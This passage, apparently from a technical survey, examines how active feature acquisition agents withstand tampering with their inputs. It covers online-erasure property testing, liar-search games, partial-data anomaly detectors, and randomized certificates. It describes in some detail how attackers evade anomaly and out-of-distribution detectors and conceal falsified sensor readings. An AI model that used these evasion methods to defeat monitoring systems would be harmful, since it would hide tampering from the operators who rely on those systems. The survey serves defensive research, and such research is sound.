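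In their two-period model, the decision maker would ideally request tests without regard to earlier results. But if the decision maker requested no test and the other party reports nothing, the other party may have no result or may be hiding a bad one. When this makes manipulation profitable, the best policy is to request more evidence after a report that favours the other party's preferred outcome. When tests are cheap for both sides, the other party has no reason to hide anything under the ideal policy.

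The equivalent for the scanner would be to require more evidence to clear a file than to flag it. The model supports this only loosely, because a patient's health can change between the model's two periods, whereas an AFA case normally stays the same.

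## What if the attacker can change the input after each query?

Work on AFA usually assumes the passive environment described earlier, where reading a feature changes nothing else. Von Kleist, Zamanian and colleagues (2025) call this the "no direct effect" assumption in *Evaluation of Active Feature Acquisition Methods for Time-varying Feature Settings*. It can fail even without an attacker. In their example, a doctor orders a coronography, an invasive scan of the heart's arteries, for a patient with chest pain. The scan can cause bleeding, infection or low blood pressure, so it may change what later tests find.

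The assumption that tests don't change the patient matters most when researchers evaluate an agent on old hospital records. The records contain only the tests doctors chose, and the agent would choose others. With the assumption, researchers can estimate the missing values statistically and replay any agent on the completed records. Without it, they need records in which doctors made the same choices as the agent in the same situations and based those choices only on recorded information. Von Kleist and colleagues show that if the doctors also relied on unrecorded information, researchers cannot in general determine from the records how well the agent would do.

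An online attacker deliberately breaks the assumption that the input doesn't react to the agent's choices. Replaying old medical records can't reveal the damage, because their values were fixed before the agent made any queries. Theoretical computer scientists instead prove what an algorithm can achieve against every possible strategy of such an attacker.

### Erasing values after each answer

*Sublinear-Time Computation in the Presence of Online Erasures* (Kalemaj, Raskhodnikova and Varma, 2021) introduced the model that most of this research uses. An algorithm reads the entries of a large table one at a time. After each answer, an adversary may erase up to t entries. The algorithm discovers an erasure only when it queries the erased entry and receives a special symbol instead of a value. The adversary knows the whole table, the queries so far and the algorithm's code, but not the algorithm's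 future coin tosses.

The adversary has to wait for each answer before changing the input. If it could erase each entry as the algorithm queried it, the algorithm would never read anything. Similarly, a company under investigation must hand over the documents named in a subpoena, but it could destroy related ones that the subpoena doesn't mention.

These algorithms are property testers, which read a small part of a large object to decide whether it has a certain property. A tester must be right at least two thirds of the time, both for objects with the property and for objects that are "ε-far" from it, meaning that at least a fraction ε of their values would have to change to give them the property.

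In AFA terms, the entries are features and the tester's verdict is the label. The attacker can make up to t changes per query, so the total number of changes allowed grows as the agent reads more features.

### Linear functions: too many checks to erase

Suppose that each entry has an address x, a string of d bits, and a value f(x) of 0 or 1. The function f is linear if

f(x) + f(y) = f(x ⊕ y)

for every x and y. Sums of values are modulo 2, so 1 + 1 = 0, and ⊕ does the same to two strings bit by bit. For example, 1100 ⊕ 1010 = 0110.

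The usual test picks x and y at random, reads f(x), f(y) and f(x + y), and rejects f if f(x) + f(y) ≠ f(x + y). When f is ε-far from linear, each trial rejects it with probability at least ε, so a number of trials proportional to 1/ε is enough. But an adversary who can erase one entry per query defeats this test. Once the tester has read the entries at 1100 and 1010, the adversary knows the tester needs the entry at their bitwise sum, 0110, and erases it.

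Kalemaj and colleagues avoid this by delaying the predictable step. Their tester first reads a reserve of random entries. It then picks a random even-sized subset of the reserve, adds up the addresses of its entries and reads the entry at the resulting address. If f is linear, that value equals the sum of the subset's values. The subset has to be even-sized because some functions that are far from linear, such as the one that adds 1 to the first bit of x, pass every odd-sized check.

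A reserve of 20 entries has 524,287 nonempty even-sized subsets. An adversary who erases 1,000 entries after each answer has erased at most 20,000 by the time the tester has read all 20. If the table is large enough for each subset's sum to give a different address, that is less than 4 percent of the entries the tester might read next. Each entry added to the reserve doubles the number of possible sums but allows only 1,000 more erasures.

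The number of readings therefore only needs to grow with the logarithm of t, and no tester can improve on that rate. This is because after log₂ t readings there are at most t possible sums, and the adversary can erase them all. With 1,000 erasures per answer, every tester needs at least ten readings.

This tester chooses its queries at random, regardless of the values it has read. An AFA agent uses the values it has read, rather than chance, to choose its next query, so an attacker who sees those values can often work out what the agent will read next.

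### Sorted sequences: one check per value

A sequence of numbers is sorted if no number is larger than a later one. Without an adversary, the number of entries a tester must read to check this grows only with the logarithm of the sequence's length. Kalemaj and colleagues proved that if an adversary erases one entry after each answer, testing for sortedness is impossible, however many entries the tester reads.

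Their proof groups the positions into pairs. The first two positions hold only the values 1 and 2, the next two hold only 3 and 4, and so on. A random draw decides the arrangement of each pair. The table gives the probabilities for the first pair in two kinds of sequence.

| Values at positions 1 and 2 | Sorted sequence | Unsorted sequence |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1/3 | 0 |
| 1, 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2, 2 | 1/3 | 0 |
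| 2, 1 | 0 | 1/3 |

Whenever the tester reads one position of a pair, the adversary erases the other. In both sorted and unsorted sequences, position 1 of each pair holds a 1 with probability 2/3, and position 2 holds a 2 with probability 2/3. Reading one value from each pair therefore gives the tester no information about whether the sequence is sorted, even though about a third of the pairs in an unsorted sequence are out of order.

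Random reading doesn't stop the adversary here, because each value in these sequences takes part in only one check that could expose a violation, whereas each value of a linear function takes part in an enormous number. *Online versus Offline Adversaries in Property Testing* (Kelman, Linder and Raskhodnikova, 2024) quotes a line from the literature on these testers, "the (online) adversary cannot foil our plan if there is no plan", which doesn't hold for these sequences. Sorted sequences become testable again if they contain few distinct values relative to their length, because an out-of-order value then tends to conflict with many others.

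A lender that can spot a false income only by comparing the application form with a tax return has the same problem as the tester of sorted sequences. If the applicant can make the return unavailable after the lender reads the form, the lender can't detect the false income, no matter what order it asks its other questions in.

A tester can recover erased evidence if the input contains extra copies. Kelman and colleagues consider strings made of one word written twice. Once the tester reads a letter, an adversary can hide any mismatch by erasing the corresponding letter in the other copy. But if the input consists of many copies, the tester can read each letter from a few randomly chosen ones and check that they agree. This works even against false values, as long as the number of copies exceeds roughly t times the square of the number of readings.

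Copies are much less useful against a static attacker, who can make the same change in all of them beforehand. Kelman and colleagues used this difference to construct a property that a tester can check with a constant number of readings when the adversary makes one change per query. Testing the same property takes a number of readings that grows almost in proportion to the input's length if the adversary can instead erase a small fraction of the input in advance. The pattern reverses for sorted sequences, so neither attacker is always more dangerous. But the comparison is uneven because the static attacker in Kelman and colleagues' construction erases far more values in total.

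### What a predictable agent loses

A tester that uses no randomness gets only one true answer. After each query, the adversary can run the tester's code to find which entry it will read next, then erase that entry. Kelman and colleagues conclude that no such tester can check any nontrivial property.

Many AFA agents work this way, including any greedy agent that always reads the highest-scoring feature. An attacker who knew the agent's policy and could erase any unread feature would leave the agent with only one reading.

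A little randomness gives only a little protection. Suppose that an agent tosses ten coins at the start to choose one of 1,024 acquisition policies. After each answer, the adversary lists the policies that fit the queries so far and erases the t features that those policies are most likely to read next. Any feature it spares is the next choice of at most 1/(t + 1) of the remaining policies. Each new true answer therefore shrinks the list to at most that fraction of its size. In general, r coin tosses buy at most

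r / log₂(t + 1)

true answers after the first. With one erasure per query, the agent can get at most ten more before the adversary knows its policy. With three erasures per query, it can get at most five.

The five-test scanner described earlier runs its tests in a fixed order. If an attacker can make one unread test crash after each result, the scanner gets a true result from test 1 and nothing from the others. If it ran the tests in random order, it would get 2.2 true results on average. A scanner that ran five tests picked at random from 100 would get about 4.9 true results on average, because the attacker would rarely guess which test came next.

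Kelman, Meir and colleagues (2025), in *Homomorphism Testing with Resilience to Online Manipulations*, turn this into a general bound. For each query, take the highest probability that any single entry has of being the one read, given all the queries so far. Let α be the sum of these probabilities over all the queries. If the adversary manipulates T entries in total, the chance that the tester reads any of them is at most

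αT + β

where β allows for the rare runs in which the queries are more predictable than usual.

The phrase "given all the queries so far" is essential. In the usual linearity test, each of the three queries is uniformly random by itself, but the first two determine the third. Similarly, an AFA agent might read every feature equally often across a thousand patients and still be completely predictable on each individual patient.

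An AFA agent would be harder to make unpredictable than a linearity tester. The tester can pick its final sum at random because every sum is an equally good check. An AFA agent saves money by reading the few features most informative for the case. If it drew its next reading at random from its ten best candidates, an attacker who could alter three of those would succeed 30 percent of the time. Drawing from a longer list would reduce the risk, but the agent would then read less informative features.

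The theorems also concern exact mathematical properties rather than learned classifiers. One failed equation proves that a function is not linear, whereas one abnormal blood result only makes a diagnosis more likely. A tester may give either answer for an object that nearly has the property, but a classifier has to classify borderline patients too. On the other hand, the adversary in the theorems can erase any entry, which few real attackers can do. The results identify a weakness that AFA agents share, but they don't establish how many readings a medical agent would need.

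### From erased values to false ones

A false value is more dangerous than an erased one because the agent can't tell that it's false. Kalemaj and colleagues showed that a guarantee against erasures also covers false values if, at least two thirds of the time, the algorithm gives the right answer without reading any erased entry.

Suppose an algorithm runs twice with the same random choices, and an adversary erases certain entries in the first run and falsifies the same entries in the second. If the first run never queries an erased entry, the second makes the same queries, receives the same values and gives the same answer. An algorithm that responds to an erasure by querying another entry has no such guarantee, because in the second run it would accept the false value instead.

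Kalemaj and colleagues' linearity tester meets the condition, but their tester for quadratic functions does not. In *Property Testing with Online Adversaries* (2023), Ben-Eliezer, Kelman and colleagues designed new testers around this condition. The testers choose each query almost uniformly at random from a large part of the input, so they are much more likely to find a violation than to read a manipulated entry. The linearity tester resists false values with the fewest possible queries, up to a constant factor. *On Optimal Testing of Linearity* (2024) simplifies the method. Its tester can wrongly reject a linear function only after reading a manipulated value, and the probability of that is at most 3/64.

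Properties with more rigid checks require more queries. The usual test for polynomials of degree d picks d + 1 random points and reads all their combinations, so the first few queries determine most of the others. Ben-Eliezer and colleagues proved that, for d of at least 2, the number of queries must grow at least as fast as (log t)^d. *Adversarial Low Degree Testing* (2023) gives a tester that needs about (log t)^(3d+3). In the latest result, Kelman, Meir and colleagues extend the efficient method for linear functions to homomorphisms, the maps between finite groups that preserve the group operation. Their tester resists false values even when the adversary can save unused changes for later.

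When testing whether a sequence is sorted, it matters a lot whether the adversary can save changes for later. A tester can still succeed against an adversary who must use each change at once or lose it, provided the adversary makes slightly less than one change per query. An adversary who can save changes defeats every tester at a much lower rate, roughly ε changes per query. Most queries reveal nothing suspicious, so this adversary can wait until the tester reads one element of an out-of-order pair and then remove the other.

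Ben-Eliezer and colleagues also found that if the tester can make two queries before the adversary reacts, it can test whether a sequence is sorted with the same number of queries as when there is no adversary. This holds even if the number of entries the adversary falsifies between pairs of queries is nearly proportional to the length of the sequence.

An AFA agent could copy this by requesting two features together when each is mainly useful as a check on the other. For example, a lender could ask for the application form and the tax return at the same time. This makes the agent less adaptive, because it must choose the second feature before it knows the value of the first.

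### Searching with a liar

An older theory asks how many false answers a questioner can tolerate. Spencer and Winkler (1992), in *Three Thresholds for a Liar*, studied a version of Twenty Questions in which one player thinks of one of n objects and the other asks yes/no questions to identify it with certainty. The answerer may lie in up to a fraction r of the answers. The largest tolerable fraction depends on the rules:

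| Rule | Tolerable share of lies |
|---|---|
| The answerer sees all the questions before answering any | Below 1/4 |
| The questioner chooses each question after hearing the previous answer | Below 1/3 |
| As above, and lies never exceed the fraction r at any point in the game | Below 1/2 |

The number of questions needed grows only with log n below the threshold, but above it the questioner cannot win once there are enough objects.

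The threshold of 1/4 arises because fixed questions give each object a list of Q true answers. With many objects, two of these lists must differ in at most about half their places. The answerer can give answers midway between those two lists, which takes about Q/4 lies whichever of the two objects is the real one.

An adaptive questioner can tolerate a larger share of lies, r, but not more than 1/3. Suppose three objects are still possible. Any yes/no question puts at least two of them on the same side, and the answerer gives the answer that fits those two, so each answer is a lie about at most one of the three. The questioner can rule out an object only after more than rQ answers have been lies about it, and the answerer can keep the number of lies about each of the last two objects roughly equal. Finding the object therefore takes about 3rQ questions, which is more than Q if r is above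 1/3.

Adaptivity helps here because it lets the questioner limit further questions to places where the answers conflict. The winning strategies work even if the answerer knows them in advance, whereas predictable choices were a weakness against erasures.

*On Playing “Twenty Questions” with a Liar* (Dhagat, Gács and Winkler, 1991) studies a restricted version that is closer to AFA. The questioner tries to identify a number by asking only about single digits of its binary form, such as whether the third digit is 1. This resembles reading one yes/no feature at a time, whereas Spencer and Winkler's questioner can ask about any set of objects.

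Suppose the questioner has 100 questions and the answerer may lie ten times. With a fixed list, the questioner must ask about each digit 21 times to be sure that the true answers outnumber the lies, so 100 questions are enough for four digits. An adaptive questioner can begin by asking about each digit 11 times. If all 11 answers agree, they must be true, since the answerer has only ten lies. Resolving the disagreements takes at most ten more questions in total, so 98 questions are enough for eight digits.

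Adaptivity doubles the number of digits, but the total remains small. With 1,000 questions and 100 lies, the limit is still four digits without adaptivity and eight with it, because the answerer can use all the extra lies on one digit. If the questions were unrestricted, the questioner could identify an object from a set of any size, given enough questions, even if a tenth of the answers were lies.

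AFA agents have a further handicap because once an attacker has falsified a stored feature, an agent gets the same false value every time it reads that feature. In these games, by contrast, the answerer decides whether to lie each time the questioner repeats a question, so repetition can produce a contradiction. To use the adaptive strategy, an agent would need separate measurements of the same fact, such as blood tests from different laboratories, and the attacker would have to be unable to falsify them all.

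## Can the agent tell from the features it has read that an input was tampered with?

An agent can recognise some strange inputs after reading only a few features, but the published tests used inputs that nobody had designed to escape detection. In 2021, Li and colleagues built a detector for strange inputs and warned that an adversary could fool it by changing unread features. It was mostly good at noticing pictures of the wrong kind. Researchers acting as attackers have defeated other detectors that had access to the whole input, and an attacker has less to imitate when an agent reads fewer features.

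### How the detector works

The agent can try to detect tampering by flagging any input that gets a low probability from a generative model trained on ordinary cases. This often fails for images and other data with many features, because such models do not reliably give foreign inputs a lower probability than ordinary ones.

Li and colleagues instead use the gradient of the log density, which measures how steeply and in which direction the probability rises around an input. Suppose healthy body temperatures follow a bell curve with a mean of 37°C and a standard deviation of 0.5. The gradient at temperature x is (37 − x)/0.5², which is 0 at 37°C and −8 at 39°C. A gradient far from 0 therefore means the value is far from normal.

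The detector works in four steps:

1. A neural network learns to estimate the gradient for any subset of features. Training takes an ordinary case x, adds random noise of standard deviation σ to get x̃, and hides a random subset of the features. For the remaining features, the network has to output (x − x̃)/σ², which points from the noisy case back to the original. The best average guess at this vector is the gradient of the log density of the noisy data.
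2. When the agent has read some features of a new case, the network estimates their gradient at ten noise levels. The lengths of these gradients, n₁ to n₁₀, summarise the case.
3. A second model, fitted to ordinary cases, estimates how probable those ten lengths are, given the set o of features read. The anomaly score is −log p(n₁, …, n₁₀ | o).
4. The detector flags the case if the score exceeds a threshold.

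The second model is necessary because the normal length depends on how many features the agent has read. The gradient is usually about 2 units long for four independent features, each with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and about 10 units long for 100 such features. A length of 5 is suspiciously large for four features but suspiciously small for 100, because 100 features are rarely all close to their means.

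A single detector handles every subset of features, so the agent could check an input for tampering after each reading. But the detector trains on random subsets, whereas a trained agent reads particular ones. An attacker who can influence which features the agent reads might lead it to a subset on which the detector's estimates are poor. Neither version of the work tests this.

### How well it recognised foreign images

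The tests measured AUROC, the AUC defined earlier. Here it is the chance that a randomly chosen foreign image gets a higher anomaly score than a randomly chosen ordinary one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Li and colleagues based their detector on MSMA, which requires every feature, and compared the two.

| Ordinary images | Foreign images | Detector for any subset | MSMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | MNIST (handwritten digits) | 96.6% | 82.6% |
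| SVHN (house numbers) | CIFAR-10 (photographs) | 97.8% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 74.7% | 95.5% |
| MNIST | Omniglot (handwritten characters) | 99.6% | – |

Li and colleagues describe this as a test of fully observed detection, so both detectors apparently had the complete image. The first row therefore shows the effect of training a detector on many subsets, rather than the effect of seeing less of an image. They suggest that this training can act as a regulariser, meaning that it discourages the network from fitting accidents of the training data. The improvement did not extend to CIFAR-10, where about one comparison in four came out wrong, against one in 22 for MSMA.

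A separate experiment tested whether a detector could recognise foreign images from only the pixels an agent had chosen to read. The ordinary images were house numbers and the foreign ones were CIFAR-10 photographs. The detector did worse with pixels chosen by an agent trained only for accuracy than with pixels read at random. Li and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between predicting accurately and detecting foreign images. For example, the few pixels that best separate a 3 from an 8 may look much the same in a photograph of a lorry.

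### Rewarding the agent for useful evidence

To reduce this conflict, Li and colleagues gave the agent an extra reward from the detector when it finished reading. In the 2021 version, the reward is log p(n₁, …, n₁₀ | o), which is high when the features look typical. Their stated aim is to reduce false alarms. In the 2024 version, Li and Oliva reverse the sign to reward a high anomaly score, reasoning that atypical features may expose foreign inputs.

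The 2021 experiments had already tried both signs of the reward. Both improved detection with little loss of accuracy, which is odd because they push the agent in opposite directions. A detector needs a wide gap between the scores of ordinary and foreign inputs, but neither reward measures that gap because the agent trains only on ordinary images. For example, reading the corners of an image might give average scores of 2 for ordinary images and 3 for foreign ones, while reading the centre gives 6 and 9. The 2021 reward would then favour the corners and the 2024 reward the centre. Which is better for detection depends on how much the scores vary from image to image.

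The sign could matter more when someone has tampered with the input. An agent that has learned to look for typical values might avoid the features that would reveal the tampering. The opposite sign might lead it towards those features, but could also make it prefer features that vary a lot for reasons unrelated to tampering.

With the 2021 reward, the agent did better than random reading on the house numbers and was about as accurate as the agent trained for accuracy alone. The reward also helped agents whose task was to reconstruct the unread pixels, especially when they could read only a few.

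The 2024 article has no updated figures to compare with the table above. Li and Oliva present results as graphs for agents trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and again find better detection at similar accuracy. They leave out the house numbers and the comparison with MSMA. Both versions report AUROC without fixing a threshold, so they do not show how many foreign inputs the agent would catch at a tolerable rate of false alarms. Even at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, a clinic that sees 1,000 ordinary patients would have to follow up 50 false alarms.

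### Why tampering is harder to recognise

If an agent expects house numbers and is given a photograph of a lorry, almost any few pixels it reads will contain some evidence that the image doesn't belong. An attacker, by contrast, starts from a valid input and changes as little as possible. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that standard benchmarks for out-of-distribution detectors cover natural changes and image corruption but leave out adversarial examples, which are hard to spot as outliers.

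Any detector has to let most genuine cases through, including ones with the label the attacker wants. An attacker who copies one of these cases exactly will get the same score and label, so a detector can stop only attackers who cannot copy enough features.

Partial observation makes imitation easier. To imitate a healthy person for a classifier that reads all 50 features, an attacker may have to match all 50. A patient who knows the mortality questionnaire's policy has to match at most eight answers, apart from the age, sex and race on file. The search through all 256 possible interviews, described earlier, can account for the detector as well as the policy and the predictor just by discarding any interview that the detector would flag.

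In the five-test scanner example, an attacker disguises a malicious file so that it passes tests 1 and 2, and the scanner stops after those two clearances. This may leave little evidence of tampering, because 34 percent of ordinary files produce the same record. If a detector is allowed to wrongly flag up to 5 percent of ordinary files, it can catch at most 5/34, or about 15 percent, of the disguised ones, and only if all its false alarms are on files with two clearances.

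Running all five tests would produce two clearances followed by three flags. An operator who expected this attack could look for that sequence, which only 1.3 percent of ordinary files produce. A detector based on rarity alone would not single it out, because it is one of 20 equally rare sequences with a three-to-two split, which together account for 26 percent of ordinary files. More readings make detection possible here, but only if the operator has some idea of what the attacker will do.

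### When the attacker knows the detector

Apparently no one has published an attack on the partial-data detector itself. The closest evidence comes from detectors that work on complete images. In *TriScore*, Gursoy and Mansard (2026) combined three warning signs: unusual overall evidence in a network's outputs, a prediction close to the boundary with another class, and an answer that changes when the image is flipped or cropped. Against attackers who ignored the detector, the combination had the highest average AUROC of the methods they compared on each of four networks.

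They then attacked both the classifier and the detector. Each step of the attack changed the image to make the correct label less likely and to lower the anomaly score. A weight, λ, set the importance of lowering the score. The attacker could change each pixel by up to 4/255. The table gives the share of images that the network misclassified and the detector missed, with the detection threshold set to allow 5 percent false alarms.

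| Network | λ = 0 (ignores the detector) | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 2 | λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 77.0% | 96.0% | 95.3% | 70.7% | 26.2% | 24.2% |
| RegNet | 44.7% | 97.2% | 97.1% | 87.4% | 17.6% | 14.8% |
| ViT-B/16 | 33.2% | 82.4% | 86.5% | 80.6% | 24.7% | 20.2% |
| Swin-T | 16.3% | 98.9% | 99.3% | 97.4% | 31.0% | 21.6% |

With the best weight, the attack succeeded on 86 to 99 percent of images. It succeeded on nearly all images on Swin-T, where the detector had seemed strongest. The attacked images also got past five simpler detectors at least 99 percent of the time, although the attack had not targeted them. Gursoy and Mansard conclude that their detector is not robust to an attacker who takes it into account.

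The last two columns show that the attack achieved almost nothing at λ = 4. It seems to succeed on 15 to 24 percent of images, but the networks misclassified 15 to 24 percent of these images before any attack. The attack put too much weight on lowering the score and too little on changing the label. Someone who tested a defence only at that setting could easily mistake a badly tuned attack for a good detector.

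Other designs have had similar trouble. *A Few Large Shifts* (2025) describes a detector that checks for inconsistencies between the layers of a network. When an attacker targeted both the classifier and the detector, the detector alone had a robust accuracy of only 21 to 23 percent at a 5 percent false alarm rate.

The partial-data detector uses different evidence, but its gradient lengths are not a reliable sign of tampering either. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) reports that a single length is too sensitive to the noise level to fully separate natural from adversarial images. Using ten noise levels should help. However, the detector consists of neural networks, so a white-box attacker can calculate how each change to a read feature would affect the anomaly score and use that in the attack.

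One proposed fix is to smooth the detection score. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) scores noisy copies of an input and combines the median with a measure of how stable the score is. It tests this with white-box attacks that follow the gradient of the underlying score, which may understate what an attacker could do by also accounting for the smoothing. The method also suits pixels better than questionnaires, because a yes-or-no answer can't be changed by a small amount.

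These image results only partly apply to AFA. The attacker could adjust every pixel, which allows much more freedom than giving a few false answers. An AFA agent may also change which features it reads in response to the attack, which makes a gradient search harder. But the search over 256 interviews needs no gradients, so this difficulty would do little to protect a short questionnaire.

### Do the features agree with one another?

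Many features in tables of medical or financial data are related, which can also help reveal tampering. Body mass index, for instance, is calculated from height and weight, so if someone alters only the weight, the three values no longer agree.

*Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) tested whether anomaly detectors notice attacks that try to keep the relations between features intact. In one of its datasets, the task is to predict which of 83,978 intensive-care patients will die. The attacker could change 45 of the 74 features. Five of these 45 depended on other features in ways the attacker could not calculate exactly, so the attack used regression models to fill in values that fitted the rest of the record.

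One detector, an isolation forest, measures how easily random splits of the data separate a case from the others. It flagged 95 to 97 percent of the examples from a crude attack, but only 20 to 30 percent from a subtler one. It flagged fewer than 30 percent when the attacker prepared the changes on an imitation of the target model and concentrated on important features. On video transmission data, attacks prepared on an imitation almost never raised an alarm, though only about half fooled the classifier. False alarms stayed below 5 percent throughout. None of these attacks was designed to evade the detectors, so an attacker who aimed to do so would presumably escape detection more often.

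Itzhakev and colleagues also propose comparing each case with genuine members of its predicted class. A dying patient's altered record might look ordinary among all patients but strange among survivors. This comparison could help a full-information classifier more than an AFA agent, because the agent tends to stop once the features it has read look typical of one class.

Rules the attacker knows are an even weaker obstacle, because the attacker can build them into the search for an adversarial input. *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) does this for neural networks that classify tabular data.

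*Constrained Concealment Attacks against Reconstruction-based Anomaly Detectors in Industrial Control Systems* (Erba, Taormina and colleagues, 2019) gives a better idea of how much of the input an attacker has to control. It studies water networks in which a detector learns to reconstruct normal sensor readings and raises an alarm when the reconstruction is poor. The attacker interferes with the water system and falsifies the readings to hide the interference.

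In a simulated network with 43 sensors, the detector identified 60 percent of the time steps under attack. Replaying genuine readings from an earlier day on every sensor reduced this to zero. Replaying readings on only some sensors usually raised more alarms than replaying none, because the old readings no longer matched the current ones. On average, replay began to help the attacker only when they controlled about 40 sensors. But replaying readings on just the sensors attached to one controller cut detection to 36 percent.

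An attacker who knows the detector needs to falsify far fewer sensors. Erba and colleagues reduced detection from 68 to 12 percent by falsifying four of the 82 sensors on a real test network. They searched for values that the detector would reconstruct well, so the false readings stayed consistent with the genuine ones. An attacker who knew only how the system normally behaved could train a neural network that could produce plausible readings in about five milliseconds, fast enough to use while the system was running.

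These detectors received every sensor reading, whereas an AFA agent compares only the features it has read. If it reads four of 43 sensors and the attacker controls those four, a simple replay should work as well as if the attacker controlled the whole network. But the attacker has to control the features the agent reads. An attacker who can falsify 25 of 50 features, without knowing or influencing which eight the agent will read, would control all eight only about 0.2 percent of the time if the agent chose them at random.

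AFA agents also tend to skip the features most useful for such checks. A consistency check requires reading a feature whose value the agent can already predict, and agents avoid acquiring those features. For example, after reading a patient's height and weight, an agent has no reason to look up the body mass index on file unless someone may have changed one of the three.

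## How can an agent choose features so that tampering does less harm?

An agent can read features in an order the attacker can't predict, demand more evidence before it stops, look at a case from another angle, or choose features that can replace one another. Each defence usually requires extra readings or lowers accuracy on cases nobody has tampered with. Most of the evidence comes from image classifiers, moving cameras and teams of robots. Apparently nobody has tested any of these defences on an AFA agent.

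### Reading in a random order

The five-test scanner from earlier stops after two tests if their results match. When it runs its tests in a fixed order from 1 to 5, an attacker who disguises a malicious file from tests 1 and 2 always gets it through. Suppose the scanner instead draws a new random order for each file, and all five tests would have flagged this file without the disguise. The attack then succeeds only if the scanner runs tests 1 and 2 first, in either order. They are one of ten equally likely first pairs, so the attack succeeds one time in ten.

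The improvement is smaller for malicious files in general, because about two thirds of them already pass at least one test by accident. The table shows the share of all malicious files that get through. The attacker knows every test result in advance, and the order of the tests if it is fixed.

| Scanner | Tests read, on average | No tampering | One false result | Two false results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
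| Fixed order, stops at 90% confidence | 2.74 | 7.3% | 42.7% | 100% |
| Random order, stops at 90% confidence | 2.74 | 7.3% | 28.3% | 66.4% |
| Majority of all five tests | 5.00 | 5.8% | 26.3% | 67.2% |

Reading features in random order removes most of the disadvantage of stopping early, and here it doesn't reduce accuracy, because the tests are equally accurate and err independently. If the features differed in quality, an agent reading in random order would read some worse ones. If one feature shows which others matter, as in the example of fifty-one features, reading at random wastes most of the budget.

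Randomness also gives a persistent attacker more chances. If each attempt has a one in ten chance of success, an attacker who can resubmit a file has a better than even chance of getting it through within seven tries.

### Turning random reading into a certificate

*Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation* (Levine and Feizi, 2019) uses random pixel selection to prove that an attacker who alters a few pixels cannot change a label. The system has a network vote repeatedly on an image's label and returns the label with the most votes. For each vote, the network receives k randomly chosen pixels, with a symbol for "missing" in place of the others.

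Suppose the image has d pixels and the attacker has altered r of them. The chance that a random subset misses every altered pixel is

C(d − r, k) / C(d, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. MNIST images have 784 pixels. With 45 pixels per vote and eight altered pixels, the chance is about 0.62.

A subset that misses all the altered pixels is the same in the original and altered images, so the network returns the same label for both. An attacker who alters eight pixels can therefore change at most 38 percent of the votes. A label with more than 88 percent of the votes thus has a certificate that it will keep more than half of them after any such attack. The system can't try every subset, so Levine and Feizi estimated the vote shares from 10,000 random ones, which gives the certificate 95 percent confidence.

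They measured the median certificate, the largest number of altered pixels for which the system provably returns the right label on at least half the test images.

| Images | Pixels in the image | Pixels per vote | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy of an ordinary network | Median certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 45 | 96.7% | 99.1% | 8 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,024 | 75 | 78.3% | 93.0% | 7 pixels |
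| ImageNet | 50,176 | 1,000 | 61.0% | 76.2% | 16 pixels |

Using more pixels per vote makes the system more accurate but weakens its guarantee. With 100 pixels per vote, accuracy on MNIST rises to 98.8 percent and the median certificate falls to four pixels. The certificates understate the system's robustness, at least against the one attack Levine and Feizi tried. That attack had to alter a median of 31 pixels to defeat the version with 45 pixels per vote, compared with nine for an ordinary network.

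The proof can't certify any image once more than half the subsets contain an altered pixel, because the altered pixels could then overturn even a unanimous vote. With 45 pixels per vote on MNIST, this happens at 12 altered pixels. For 25 altered pixels, *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks* (2020) reports a best certified accuracy of 7.6 percent on MNIST and 13.3 percent on CIFAR-10. The MNIST system used five pixels per vote and classified only 32 percent of unaltered images correctly.

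Jia and colleagues later tightened the analysis. *Provable Robustness Against a Union of ℓ0 Adversarial Attacks* (2023) calls the improved method the state of the art for certificates against a limited number of altered features, and says the original guarantees are often loose when that number is large. *Certified Robustness against Sparse Adversarial Perturbations via Data Localization* (2024) compares its own classifier, Box-NN, with both versions, and warns that the median certificate captures only a small part of a system's performance.

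This kind of certificate requires many readings in AFA because every vote needs a new set. Fifty random subsets of 45 pixels would together cover about 95 percent of an MNIST image, and Levine and Feizi used thousands of subsets. An agent that examines each case once produces only one vote, so the theorem limits only its probability of error. If its random pixel choices lead it to the right label 95 percent of the time on a clean image, they will still do so at least 57 percent of the time after an attacker alters eight pixels.

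Short questionnaires leave even less room. An agent that reads eight of 50 features at random has an 84 percent chance of missing a single false answer, but if there are four false answers, it has only a 49 percent chance of missing them all.

### Extending the guarantee to adaptive agents

Levine and Feizi's method chooses pixels without looking at their values, whereas an AFA agent uses each value to choose the next feature. A short argument extends their guarantee to an AFA agent, but this is an inference made here, not a result from their paper.

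Suppose a static attacker alters a set S of features, turning the case x into x′. The agent makes its random choices by tossing coins. Imagine running it on both versions with the same coin tosses:

1. The agent starts in the same state in both runs, so it reads the same first feature.
2. If that feature is outside S, it has the same value in both runs. The agent therefore makes the same next choice, whether to read another feature or to stop.
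3. The runs stay identical until the agent reads a feature in S. If it stops before doing so, it predicts the same label in both.

The predictions can differ only when the coin tosses lead the agent to an altered feature. For any label y,

|P(agent predicts y on x′) − P(agent predicts y on x)| ≤ P(agent reads a feature in S on x)

Let πᵢ be the probability that the agent reads feature i on the clean case. If the attacker can alter r features, the right-hand side is at most the sum of the r largest values of πᵢ.

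These probabilities add up to the average number of features the agent reads. An agent that reads four of 100 features, each equally likely to be read, has πᵢ = 0.04 for each, so two altered features can change the probability of any label by at most 0.08. If it read 20 features, the limit would be 0.40. Partial observation helps the defender here, because an altered feature affects the prediction only if the agent reads it. But the agent must still be accurate on clean cases with so few readings, which requires many features that are about equally useful.

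The bound covers steering, because an altered feature can't redirect the agent until the agent reads it, but not a payload hidden from the tests the agent runs.

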